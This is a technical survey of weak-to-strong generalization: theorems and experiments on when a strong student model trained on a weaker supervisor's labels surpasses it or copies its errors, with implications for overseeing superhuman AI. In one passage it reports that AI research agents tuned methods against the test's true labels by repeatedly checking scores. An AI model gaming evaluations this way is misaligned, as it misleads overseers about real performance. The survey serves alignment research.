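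The theorem also requires that $q < \frac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha_i)$ and that the student disagree with the teacher or fail to be robust on at most a fraction $(1-\alpha_i+3c\alpha_i)/4$ of $S_i$.

Suppose the student is right about a correctly labeled review, and the teacher mislabeled a paraphrase of it. A robust student gives both the same answer, so it is right about the paraphrase too. To copy the teacher's mistake, a student would have to treat the two paraphrases differently or get the correctly labeled one wrong. With a large $c$, most of the teacher's mistakes have correctly labeled neighbors of this kind, so copying many of them would require many such inconsistencies or errors.

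For a fully robust student, the bound is below the teacher's error rate whenever $D_i < 1.5\,c\,\alpha_i$. For the filled cluster in the four-cluster example, no positive $c$ satisfies the condition, so this theorem gives no guarantee there either.

The case $c = 1$ is easy to work out by hand. It covers a teacher and a student that look at different parts of the input and whose errors are independent within each class, a setting that Blum and Mitchell analyzed in 1998. With two classes, the student disagrees with the teacher when exactly one of them is wrong. If the student's error rate is $m$, this happens with probability $D = m(1-\alpha) + (1-m)\alpha$, which gives

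$$m = \frac{D-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

If the teacher is wrong 20 percent of the time and the student disagrees with it 26 percent of the time, the student is wrong only 10 percent of the time. A student that disagreed 20 percent of the time would be perfect. Training cannot push disagreement below 20 percent, because the student has no access to whatever causes the teacher's errors.

For the unlabeled examples, Lang and colleagues assume that sets of student mistakes in $T_i$ expand to correctly labeled examples, and that sets of correct answers expand to mislabeled ones. If both hold with the same $c$ and $q$, and $\rho'_i$ is the share of $T_i$ where the student is not robust, then

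$$\text{student error on } T_i \;\le\; \max\left(q,\; \frac{D_i - c\,\alpha_i}{c\,(1-2\alpha_i)}\right) + \left(1+\frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\right)\rho'_i ,$$

provided that $D_i + \rho'_i < c\,(1-q-\alpha_i)$. With $c=1$, $q=0$ and a robust student, this is the same formula as above, so the student does as well on the unlabeled reviews as on the labeled ones. Full robustness is a demanding requirement, since one odd paraphrase is enough to break it. The paper also proves versions for students that agree with most neighbors of most inputs, in exchange for a stricter form of expansion.

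### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Checking expansion for every possible set of examples is computationally intractable. The theorems require expansion only for sets that some student in the chosen class could produce, and Lang and colleagues prove that expansion on these sets can be estimated from a finite sample. The estimation error falls with sample size and rises with the complexity of the student class.

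Reviews in a dataset are rarely paraphrases of each other, so the researchers generated the neighbors, as Wei and colleagues had done for images. If the teacher had mislabeled a negative review because it contained "incredible", a paraphrasing model first rewrote it without either keyword. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include "horrible", which produced a neighbor with the correct label. The researchers trained the student five times on different subsets and took the smallest expansion they measured.

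The teacher labeled only 6 percent of the reviews. Its error rate was 11 percent on negative reviews and 33 percent on positive ones. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
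| Highest student–teacher disagreement in five runs | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student error | 5% | 37% |
| Highest student error in five runs | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly separated the class in which the student reliably beat the teacher from the one in which it did not. The table uses a tighter version of the bound than the one above. Coverage expansion was substantial in both classes. The student got 86 percent of the unlabeled negative reviews and 75 percent of the unlabeled positive ones right, and its overall accuracy was 82 percent, compared with 89 percent when trained on true labels. A word-counting student trained on the same weak labels copied the teacher exactly and labeled all the remaining reviews negative, so its overall accuracy was 50 percent. It reached 85 percent with true labels, so it could learn the task, but it could also fit the teacher's mistakes exactly.

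This is good evidence that expansion can explain a real case, though it comes from a single task with a very simple teacher. Five training runs may miss the set with the worst expansion, and the computed bounds leave out the robustness terms. The test also relied on true labels, both to separate the teacher's correct labels from its wrong ones and to train a classifier that rejected paraphrases whose sentiment had changed.

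### Recovering a signal from noisy labels

Other theorems explain a student's improvement without neighborhoods. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), teacher and student are both linear models trained by ridge regression, which keeps a model from fitting noise by adding a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector to the training loss. With $d$ features, $n$ true labels and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best penalty for the teacher is $\lambda^\star = \sigma^2 d/n$. If the teacher's penalty is at or above $\lambda^\star$, the student never outperforms the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is below $\lambda^\star$, a student with more examples than features always outperforms the teacher when the student's own penalty is positive and small enough. A student with fewer examples than features loses some information,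 so its penalty must fall within a certain range, and for some teachers no penalty works.

Suppose the teacher uses no penalty and has four labels per feature, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the true weight vector has length 1. The teacher's excess error is then $1/3$. A student with unlimited unlabeled inputs can read off the teacher's weights exactly, and a penalty of $1/3$ makes it shrink them all by a quarter. Its excess error is

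$$0.75^2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.25^2 = 0.25 .$$

The teacher could have reached 0.24 itself with the best penalty. So this mechanism only makes up for the teacher's poor training and adds no information that was missing from the teacher's data.

Pretraining can add such knowledge. Moniri and Hassani modeled this by giving the student a weaker penalty along one direction, as if it had already learned in pretraining that the direction was important. If that direction was close enough to the true one, the student could beat even an optimally trained teacher.

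Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student's error on new examples can go to zero even when its teacher's labels are barely better than coin flips. The student does this despite being able to imitate the teacher perfectly and fitting every weak label in its training set. Fitting noisy labels exactly and still predicting well is called *benign overfitting*.

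In their model, the teacher trains on $n$ true labels and the student on $n^u$ weak ones. The student has $n^p$ features, and $n^r$ favored directions share a fraction $n^{-q}$ of the total variance, so a smaller $q+r$ makes each favored direction stand out more. One favored direction determines the true label. The teacher has a subset of the same features with its own values $q_w$ and $r_w$, and the true direction stands out less. Within the range that the theorem covers, the student succeeds if

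$$u > q_w + r_w - \min\{\,1-r,\; p+1-2(q+r)\,\}$$

and is reduced to guessing if $u$ is below this value. For example, let $p = 2$ for both models, $r = r_w = 0.2$, $q = 1.1$ and $q_w = 1.4$. The threshold is then 1.2. As $n$ grows, $n^{1.1}$ weak labels leave the student guessing and $n^{1.25}$ make it almost perfect.

The teacher's labels contain a small component along the true direction, and the teacher's errors are spread over very many other directions. Because the true direction stands out in the student's features, the student can learn it from many labels while the errors stay spread out. If teacher and student have the same features, the student loses this advantage, and the theorem implies that a model cannot improve itself this way. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition for benign overfitting, which is that the part of the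 true labels that the teacher's main representations miss must have little overlap with the student's main representations. Otherwise the student learns the teacher's errors along with the signal.

### Easy cues that lead to harder ones

A teacher can also help a student learn to use a cue that the teacher cannot detect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces this to examples that contain both an easy and a hard cue. The teacher labels them correctly from the easy cue, and the student learns from those labels what the hard cue means. The student can then classify examples that have only the hard cue.

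*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes the training process in such a setting. Each input has two patches with easy or hard patterns and one patch of noise. The hard patterns appear with either sign, so a linear teacher cannot learn them and guesses on inputs whose patterns are all hard. If these inputs make up a share $p_h$ of the data, the teacher's error is about $p_h/2$. The student is a small neural network that can represent both signs.

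What happens next depends on the number of weak labels. When they are scarce, the student memorizes the noise in each example and ends up fitting all the labels, including the wrong ones. It still becomes nearly perfect on new inputs if

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

is above a constant, where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of inputs with both kinds of pattern, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the strength of the hard patterns, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the dimension. Below a similar constant, its error stays above $0.12\,p_h$.

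When weak labels are abundant, the student learns both kinds of pattern before it memorizes any noise. The theorem guarantees that at some point early in training, the student gives the true label for every training example, including those the teacher mislabeled. In simulations, training past this point brought accuracy back down to about the teacher's level. Oh and colleagues do not prove this decline, but they suggest that once the student fits the correctly labeled examples, those examples hardly affect its weights, and most of the remaining training signal comes from the mislabeled ones.

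In one simulation the teacher was 85 percent accurate. A student with 75 weak labels stayed close to that, one with 2,000 did clearly better, and one with 20,000 was almost perfect early on and then declined. Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, with some digits dimmed to make them hard. The student's gain over the teacher went from −1.4 points with 500 weak labels to 2.4 points with 1,000, then fell to 0.7 points with 2,500. This rise and fall fits the theory, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

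The proofs assume that inputs with both kinds of pattern far outnumber those with only the hard kind. For code review, this would mean most programs with a subtle flaw also have an obvious one that points to the same verdict. A supervisor most needs help with programs whose only flaw is subtle, but the theorem applies only if such programs are rare.

Moniri and Hassani describe a related case in which the student has already learned the hard part of a task in pretraining and learns only the easy part from the teacher. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the student can already reason logically and learns vocabulary from the teacher. They prove that one training step on the teacher's labels adds the direction for the easy part to the student's weights without erasing the direction for the hard part. The theorem does not bound the student's error, and longer training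 could erase the hard direction.

### When the unlabeled data have a different mix

The results so far assume that the teacher's and the student's examples come from the same distribution. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, drop this assumption. A spurious correlation is a link between a class and a feature that does not define it, such as cows appearing on pastures and camels in deserts. Images that break the pattern form a minority group. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the labeled data that trains the teacher, $\eta_u$ its share of the unlabeled data and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data.

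Both models are linear on top of pretrained features. The result is simplest when teacher and student represent the groups in completely different ways and unlabeled data are plentiful. Up to a common factor, the excess errors are then

$$\text{teacher: } p_T + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 R, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 R,$$

where $R$ measures how far apart the two groups are in the teacher's features and $p_T \ge 2$ grows with the number of features the teacher uses for them. If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student always wins. Now take $p_T = 3$, $R = 50$, a balanced test set and a teacher trained with 40 percent minority examples. The teacher's error is 3.5. The student's error is 1 if the unlabeled data also have 40 percent minority examples, but 5.5 if they have only 10 percent, and no amount of additional unlabeled data will lower it.

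One might expect a balanced unlabeled set to be the best choice, but with 50 percent the student's error is 1.5, slightly worse than with 40. A fitted regression is most reliable near the average of its own training data. A student that ignores the group features in effect reads the teacher's predictions at the average of the unlabeled data, so the teacher's errors do the least damage when the two averages coincide. (If the two models represent the groups similarly, the best $\eta_u$ can be somewhere else.)

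Experiments on four image datasets with pairs of pretrained vision models showed the same pattern. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student gained more as the unlabeled data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on data with few or no minority examples, the student gained most from equally imbalanced unlabeled data, and the gain shrank as that data approached balance. Balancing the unlabeled data without knowing what the teacher was trained on could therefore make the student worse.

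Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require knowing which group an example belongs to. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on the teacher's labels for these. The second round uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss penalizes strong disagreement with the teacher less than the usual loss, $-\log p$. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1 percent, the usual loss is 4.6 and the new loss with $q = 0.7$ is 1.4.

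The second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4 to 12 percent depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21 percent on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, and by 4 and 8 percent on two others. Both parts of the method helped. When the teacher came from imbalanced data and the unlabeled set was balanced, selecting confident examples mattered more, because it removed many of the minority examples and brought the mix closer to the teacher's training data. The gain in that setting therefore comes partly from discarding the kinds of examples the teacher saw least in training.

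### Bias that more labels do not remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether a student trained on weak labels is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the right answer as the data grow without limit. In their framework, a language model answers a query by inferring a hidden concept, such as a persona, and responding according to it. The base model and the ideal aligned model share the same concepts and differ only in how often they use each one. The weak teacher uses the concepts in the right proportions but responds imperfectly under each one.

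For regression, weak training is provably inconsistent here when modeled as fitting a mixture of weak labels and the base model's own answers. The base model is biased because its proportions are wrong, and the weak labels are biased because the teacher's execution is imperfect. The mixture generally keeps some of both biases, however many labels there are. *Label refinement*, in which the base model is given some weak labels as examples and then generates new labels, does better but is also inconsistent, because the base model still gives some weight to the wrong concepts.

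A consistent procedure does exist within the framework. It takes the concepts from the base model and their proportions from the weak labels, so the teacher determines what the student should do but not how well the student does it. The procedure must match each concept in the weak labels to its counterpart in the base model, which is possible only if the teacher's version of the concept is closer to that counterpart than to any other concept. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealized and doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test, they used labels from weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. Training on the weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept the accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while a rough version of the ideal procedure kept the accuracy and transferred the persona.

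This does not contradict the positive theorems, because an inconsistent student can still be much better than its teacher, and the framework lets the student fit the teacher's bias. The result does imply that a supervisor cannot remove such a bias by collecting more weak labels.

### A student strong enough to learn the errors

There is a simple Bayesian argument that a sufficiently strong student will end up imitating its teacher. A more capable student can represent more hypotheses, and at some point these will include an accurate model of the teacher. The teacher's labels then fit this hypothesis better than they fit the truth.

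Suppose the teacher is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the student compares two hypotheses. The truth hypothesis is that the labels are the truth with 10 percent random errors, and the imitation hypothesis predicts the teacher's labels exactly. Ten typical labels contain nine correct ones and one error. The truth hypothesis gives them a probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$ and the imitation hypothesis a probability of 1, so every ten labels shift the odds toward imitation by a factor of about 26. A student that starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the truth would reach even odds after about 43 labels, and one that starts at $10^{100}$ to one would reach them after about 708. A strong initial preference for the truth, for example from pretraining, therefore only delays the switch to imitation.

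The argument assumes that the student has an exact model of the teacher, which being stronger than the teacher does not guarantee. Suppose a teacher gives equal probability to "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails". If someone samples its predictions one at a time, the results look like flips of a fair coin. A student that has both of the teacher's hypotheses may still have none for a fair coin, so it cannot match the labels. The student must be considerably more capable than the teacher to imitate it, but developers expect superhuman models to be far more capable than their supervisors.

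Wu and Sahai show that the ability to imitate the teacher does not guarantee imitation either. Their student can represent the teacher exactly and still learns the truth, because it has far more features than weak labels. They expect imitation once the labels greatly outnumber the features, or with fewer labels if the teacher's errors lie along a direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features. A more capable student may have more features, which raises the number of labels needed for imitation, but it may also represent human errors more prominently, which lowers that number. The theorems do not settle which effect is larger in a real language model.

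One possible response is to limit the weak labels' total influence by giving each new label less weight, so that the weights add up to a fixed amount. In the example above, a limit equal to 20 full labels would reduce the odds for the truth from a million to one to about 1,500 to one, and no further. Stopping training early limits the labels' influence similarly. But to set the limit, the supervisor has to know roughly how strongly the student initially favors the truth. If the limit is too strict, the student can't learn from the labels which concept the supervisor wants.

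### What a human supervisor could check

A supervisor can measure some of the quantities in these theorems without true labels, including how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, how many weak labels there are, and how often the student's answer changes under harmless edits. People can recognize some edits as harmless even when they cannot judge the original. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a program is safe still knows that renaming its variables does not affect its safety.

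The same edits can partly test whether expansion holds. In Lang and colleagues' theorem, pseudolabel correction requires mislabeled examples to have correctly labeled neighbors, so the supervisor's verdict must sometimes change under harmless edits. This was easy to arrange for a teacher whose labels depended on two words. A supervisor could have people independently label several equivalent versions of the same program. If the verdicts almost never differ between versions, $c$ is close to zero for these edits, and the theorem gives no reason to expect correction. This seems likely for a flaw that reviewers do not understand, since they will miss it whatever the variables are called. If the verdicts differ, correction is possible, but the student could still settle on the wrong verdict.

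A panel of experts with plenty of time might provide trusted labels for a few hundred cases to estimate the teacher's error rate in each class. With 500 cases from a class, the panel could estimate an error rate of 10 percent to within about 2.6 percentage points. However, the estimate would leave out errors that the panel also misses.

Choosing when to stop training is hard because the student's agreement with held-out weak labels can rise while the student gets worse. A perfect student agrees with these labels only as often as the supervisor is right, while a perfect imitator of the supervisor agrees every time. Oh and colleagues could see the student getting worse in their simulation because they had the true labels.

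Developers can choose the group proportions in the unlabeled data, such as the mix of programs by language, length or purpose, but applying Liu and colleagues' result also requires knowing the mix that the teacher learned from. A human supervisor has learned from a lifetime of experience that nobody has recorded, and people may not notice the groups that matter.

The assumptions about the student's features are the hardest to check. Most of the theorems assume that the target concept is prominent in the student's representation and that the teacher's errors are not. Checking this directly requires comparing the representation with true labels on the hard cases, but the supervisor has no true labels for those cases.

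## Experiments that moved standard semi-supervised methods to weak-to-strong training

Most weak-to-strong training experiments follow the design that Burns and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023, in which small language models replace the human supervisor and researchers check the student model's answers against known ones. Burns and colleagues also tried about ten methods from semi-supervised learning and neighboring fields, but most brought no consistent improvement.

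### Three tasks and plain finetuning

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. None had received any training beyond text prediction. They worked on three kinds of task:

- **Language tasks.** The researchers turned 22 public datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects into yes/no questions with balanced classes. A typical item is a science question with a proposed answer, which is either correct or incorrect.
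- **Chess puzzles.** The student sees the moves so far and has to write the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and then labeled another 50,000 for the student.
- **Reward modeling.** The student predicts which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on models of this kind, so this task is the closest to practical use.

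Students finetuned on the weak labels with no special method beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20 percent even across very large gaps in size, and often above 50 percent for the largest students. On chess, it was above 40 percent for some pairs of similar size but close to zero for the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, the chess PGR fell as the student grew. On reward modeling, the PGR was usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20.

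A student can have a positive PGR and still perform worse than it did before finetuning, because PGR compares the student only with its supervisor. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without finetuning. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), Somerstep and colleagues found a similar loss for written answers in their persona test, and the loss grew as the weak labels got worse. Weak labels can therefore suppress an ability that the model would otherwise have used, so a supervisor should also compare the student with the model before finetuning.

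### Borrowed methods that did not help

*Confidence thresholding* keeps only the labels with the highest confidence. FixMatch uses it to exclude unreliable pseudo-labels until the network has improved. Burns and colleagues kept the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This removed errors, because the supervisor's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. But it helped only when the weak labels were very bad, about 60 percent accurate, and the benefit disappeared once they were 70 to 80 percent accurate. This is probably because FixMatch repeats the selection throughout training, so an image excluded early can return later, while a fixed supervisor selects only once and its low-confidence examples stay excluded.

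*Consistency regularization* also brought no gain. The student rephrased each input, and an added loss penalized it for answering the two versions differently. FixMatch pairs light edits with heavy distortions, and *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student* (2026) credits this asymmetry with reviving the teacher-student approach. A paraphrase is usually about as hard as the original, so paraphrasing lacks this asymmetry. A pretrained model may also answer paraphrases consistently before the penalty is added, which would leave little to correct. A weak model that lacks the knowledge to judge a question will probably misjudge the paraphrase too, and the theorem of Lang and colleagues then gives no reason to expect a correction.

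*Noise-robust losses*, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' second round of training, work well when errors are random, because the model then gives wrong labels low probability and the loss reduces their influence. Burns and colleagues tried such losses and saw no improvement. A small model's errors depend on the example, and once the student starts to predict them, the loss no longer reduces their influence as much. Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the weak labels to make the supervisor harder to imitate. This reduced imitation but did not make the student more accurate.

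*Weight averaging* keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. Many semi-supervised methods use the averaged network as the teacher. *BoundMatch* (2025), a method for labeling every pixel of an image, does this because the averaged network's pseudo-labels are steadier than the latest network's. In the weak-to-strong experiments, averaging brought no improvement. The weak supervisor had already produced all the labels, so a steadier student could not improve them.

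Strengthening weight penalties and updating only a small part of the model did not help either. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were rather bad at imitating weak labels, so there was little imitation for these methods to prevent. Such methods could matter more for a student that imitates well. They also call these tests preliminary. They did not tune each method carefully, and they tried the consistency loss on only some of the datasets. The results cast doubt on whether the methods transfer unchanged, but better versions might still work.

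One use of unlabeled data did help. Before training on weak preference labels, the student was finetuned to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without being shown which response people preferred. This raised the PGR on reward modeling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the comparison student trained on true labels received the same finetuning. But some of the responses came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned good behavior from the text itself.

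### Later attempts with the same ideas

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the basic experiment with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama model of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The researchers then tried several ways of relying more on the student's own representation:

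- They let the trained student relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, twice. This is ordinary self-training, and it brought no consistent improvement.
- They replaced each weak label with the prevailing label among the 50 most similar examples in the student's representation. This did worse than plain finetuning on many datasets, and on most of them larger neighborhoods made it worse still.
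- They removed the 10 percent of examples whose weak labels clashed most with such predictions. This also performed poorly.

The second attempt comes close to testing the cluster assumption directly. If examples of the same class lay close together in the student's representation, and the supervisor's errors were scattered among them, a vote among neighbors should have corrected many of the errors. At least one of these conditions must have failed on many datasets. The researchers suggest a more favorable reading of the results as a whole, that plain finetuning may already elicit nearly everything this student knows about these tasks.

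In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached much higher scores by combining methods. The task was again to predict which chatbot response people prefer, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 23 percent at best. They then had nine AI agents invent and test methods, and the best one reached 97 percent after five days.

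Some of the successful methods use ideas that had failed on their own. One combines several components, including a reward for the student when it keeps its preference after the two responses swap places, and reached 93 percent. Models often favor a response because of its position, so this reward probably corrects a real inconsistency, which paraphrasing may not do. Another method estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies across examples and relies on the student's own judgment where the supervisor looks unreliable. It reached 78 percent. A third reached 75 percent by training only on examples whose weak labels match those of nearby examples in the student's representation.

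However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they tuned their methods against the test's true labels, and a human supervisor has no such score. When the researchers moved two of the methods to new tasks, both worked on mathematics but only one worked on code. They also tried the error-rate estimation method on a much larger model with production data, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The classical ideas can work in this setting, but a supervisor would need trusted labels to find out which combination works for a given task.

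### Filtering without losing the hard examples

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found a large benefit from confidence filtering. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of a set of mathematical word problems ten times. The most common answer became the label, and its share of the ten answers measured the model's confidence. They dropped the less confident labels and trained Llama 3 70B on the rest. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, this raised the student's accuracy from 75.2 to 80.3 percent and its PGR from 7 to 99 percent. (The whole gap between supervisor and comparison student was only about 5.6 points, which is why a modest gain in accuracy looks so dramatic as a PGR.)

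But stricter filtering eventually made the student worse. Although the labels kept getting more accurate, the filter removed more of the problems the student most needed to practice. On MATH, a harder collection graded from level 1 to 5, raising the threshold lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share on counting and probability from 10.8 to 4.3 percent.

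Shi and colleagues therefore added a second round. They had the first-round student answer each discarded problem ten times, then added its confident answers to the training set for a fresh copy of the large model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 81.5 percent, slightly above that of the comparison student trained on true labels. This is the usual form of self-training, except that the second teacher is more capable than the first.

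It also fits the best results from using confidence elsewhere. One method in Wen and colleagues' study trains on the more confident half of the weak labels, then on all of them with smaller updates. It reached a PGR of 68 percent, while the hand-tuned methods, which included training on confident labels alone, reached at most 23 percent. Confidence seems more useful for ordering the examples than for choosing which to discard.

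### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues also tested how the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects the student. In the simplest version, both models were linear classifiers on the same language model's representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, so the student could reproduce any of the supervisor's decisions. The student hardly improved on this supervisor. But when the researchers trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels.

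A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from an imitable supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's original ones, much as the theory would predict.

The same held when they finetuned whole language models on equally accurate sets of labels. When the wrong labels were on the longest texts, the student quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors were random, the student kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real small model, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the small model's errors, so it matters when training stops. In the most extreme test, the researchers added text to every question that stated the supervisor's label and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR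 fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. The student had the same knowledge as before, but the easiest way to fit the labels was now to copy them from the question.

The rate at which a student agrees with its supervisor roughly measures how much it copies in the ordinary experiments. With plain finetuning, this rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students must have copied some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes/no questions, and the student repeats 90 percent of its correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, the two agree on $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 81$ percent of questions. The student is right on $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 75$ percent.

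Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern and the training rewarded imitation. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when finetuning data are limited. The result is some evidence against the Bayesian argument that a strong enough student will imitate its teacher. It may not hold for human errors, though, because language models learn from human writing and may predict people far better than they predict small models.

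Lower agreement with the supervisor also doesn't guarantee that a student knows more. On chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but their PGR also fell. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's move and still choose a bad one.

### How alike supervisor and student are

If shared errors are the problem, a supervisor who fails in different places from the student should be more useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree most of the time whatever their errors look like. For plain yes/no answers, the measure is

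$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if their errors were independent. If one model is right 80 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$. An observed share of 0.79 gives a similarity of 0.4. The full version also takes account of the models' confidence.

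The researchers measured how similar the supervisor and student were in 12 pairs of models, using 15 language tasks, before any weak-to-strong training. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for those differences reduced it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. The researchers note that a correlation does not establish that dissimilarity causes the gain.

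Goel and colleagues' results complicate the idea that weak labels only elicit what the student already knows. On average, the untrained student answered 75.1 percent of questions correctly, the finetuned supervisor 79.2 percent, the student trained on weak labels 82.5 percent, and a student trained on true labels 86.3 percent. Of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels answered 42 percent correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that passed from the supervisor to the student. Some of it may be chance, because two training runs of one model also differ on borderline questions. But if even part of it is transferred knowledge, the accuracy reached by training on true labels is not the upper limit. Counting a question as correct when either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels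 gets it right would give 89.2 percent.

Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 language models, that more capable models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. When one AI model supervises another, this similarity would reduce what the student can gain and make shared errors harder to notice.

### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

A supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how good its student will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students that predict numbers. The simplest kind of student can represent some patterns in the labels and not others. It inherits any error that falls within the patterns it can represent and filters out the rest. If the student's error would be $A$ even with true labels, then

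$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent}.$$

Suppose two supervisors both have a mean squared error of 5, and $A$ is 2. The first supervisor's error consists of 4 units that the student cannot represent and 1 that it can, so its student has an error of $2 + 1 = 3$. The second supervisor's error consists of 1 unit that the student cannot represent and 4 that it can, so its student has an error of $2 + 4 = 6$. Although the supervisors are equally accurate, only the first student improves on its supervisor, while the second does worse. It can even be best to give most of the weight to the less accurate of two supervisors, if the student filters out most of its errors.

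Unlabeled data generally can't show whether training on a weak supervisor's labels will help or hurt. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different true labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Without trusted labels, a rule for deciding whether to train on the supervisor's labels can't distinguish the two situations, so it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

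A few trusted labels can settle the choice. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ trusted labels, a simple method of weighting the supervisors has an expected error that exceeds the best possible by at most $v(m-1)/n$, where $v$ bounds the average squared size of the labels. For labels between −1 and 1, five supervisors and 100 trusted labels, the bound is 0.04. It does not depend on the number of features in the student's representation. One lesson that transfers from the classical setting is that trusted labels too few to teach the task can still be enough to choose between candidates produced by training on weak labels.

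The result covers only linear models, and Li and Cai tested it only on artificial data. The trusted labels must come from the same distribution as the task, and they can miss rare kinds of input. Results from Burns and colleagues suggest that a similar division of labor could work in language models. A linear classifier trained on true labels was 72 percent accurate on the base model's representation and 78 percent accurate after the model had been finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning the model on true labels instead gave 82 percent. So finetuning on the weak labels made the right answer easier to read out of the model, even though some of those labels were wrong.

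### Training on easy examples only

Experiments in the easy-label regime, the closest to the classical setting, use correct labels, so the training and test data differ only in difficulty. In Burns and colleagues' chess test, models trained on easy puzzles improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well above their training range. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

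For the language tasks, the researchers rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They trained students on the same number of questions below each difficulty cutoff, always with true labels. Accuracy generally rose as the cutoff allowed harder questions, so training only on easy examples lowered accuracy even without label errors. Large students often still did well with easy examples. Small students got worse again when the training questions became too hard for them.

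Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined the question in more detail. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions and estimated difficulty with a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

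which is 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal and 88 percent when ability is 2 units higher. They sorted each set into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training transferred best to neighboring levels and less well as the distance grew. Over large distances, the trained model sometimes did worse than it had without training.

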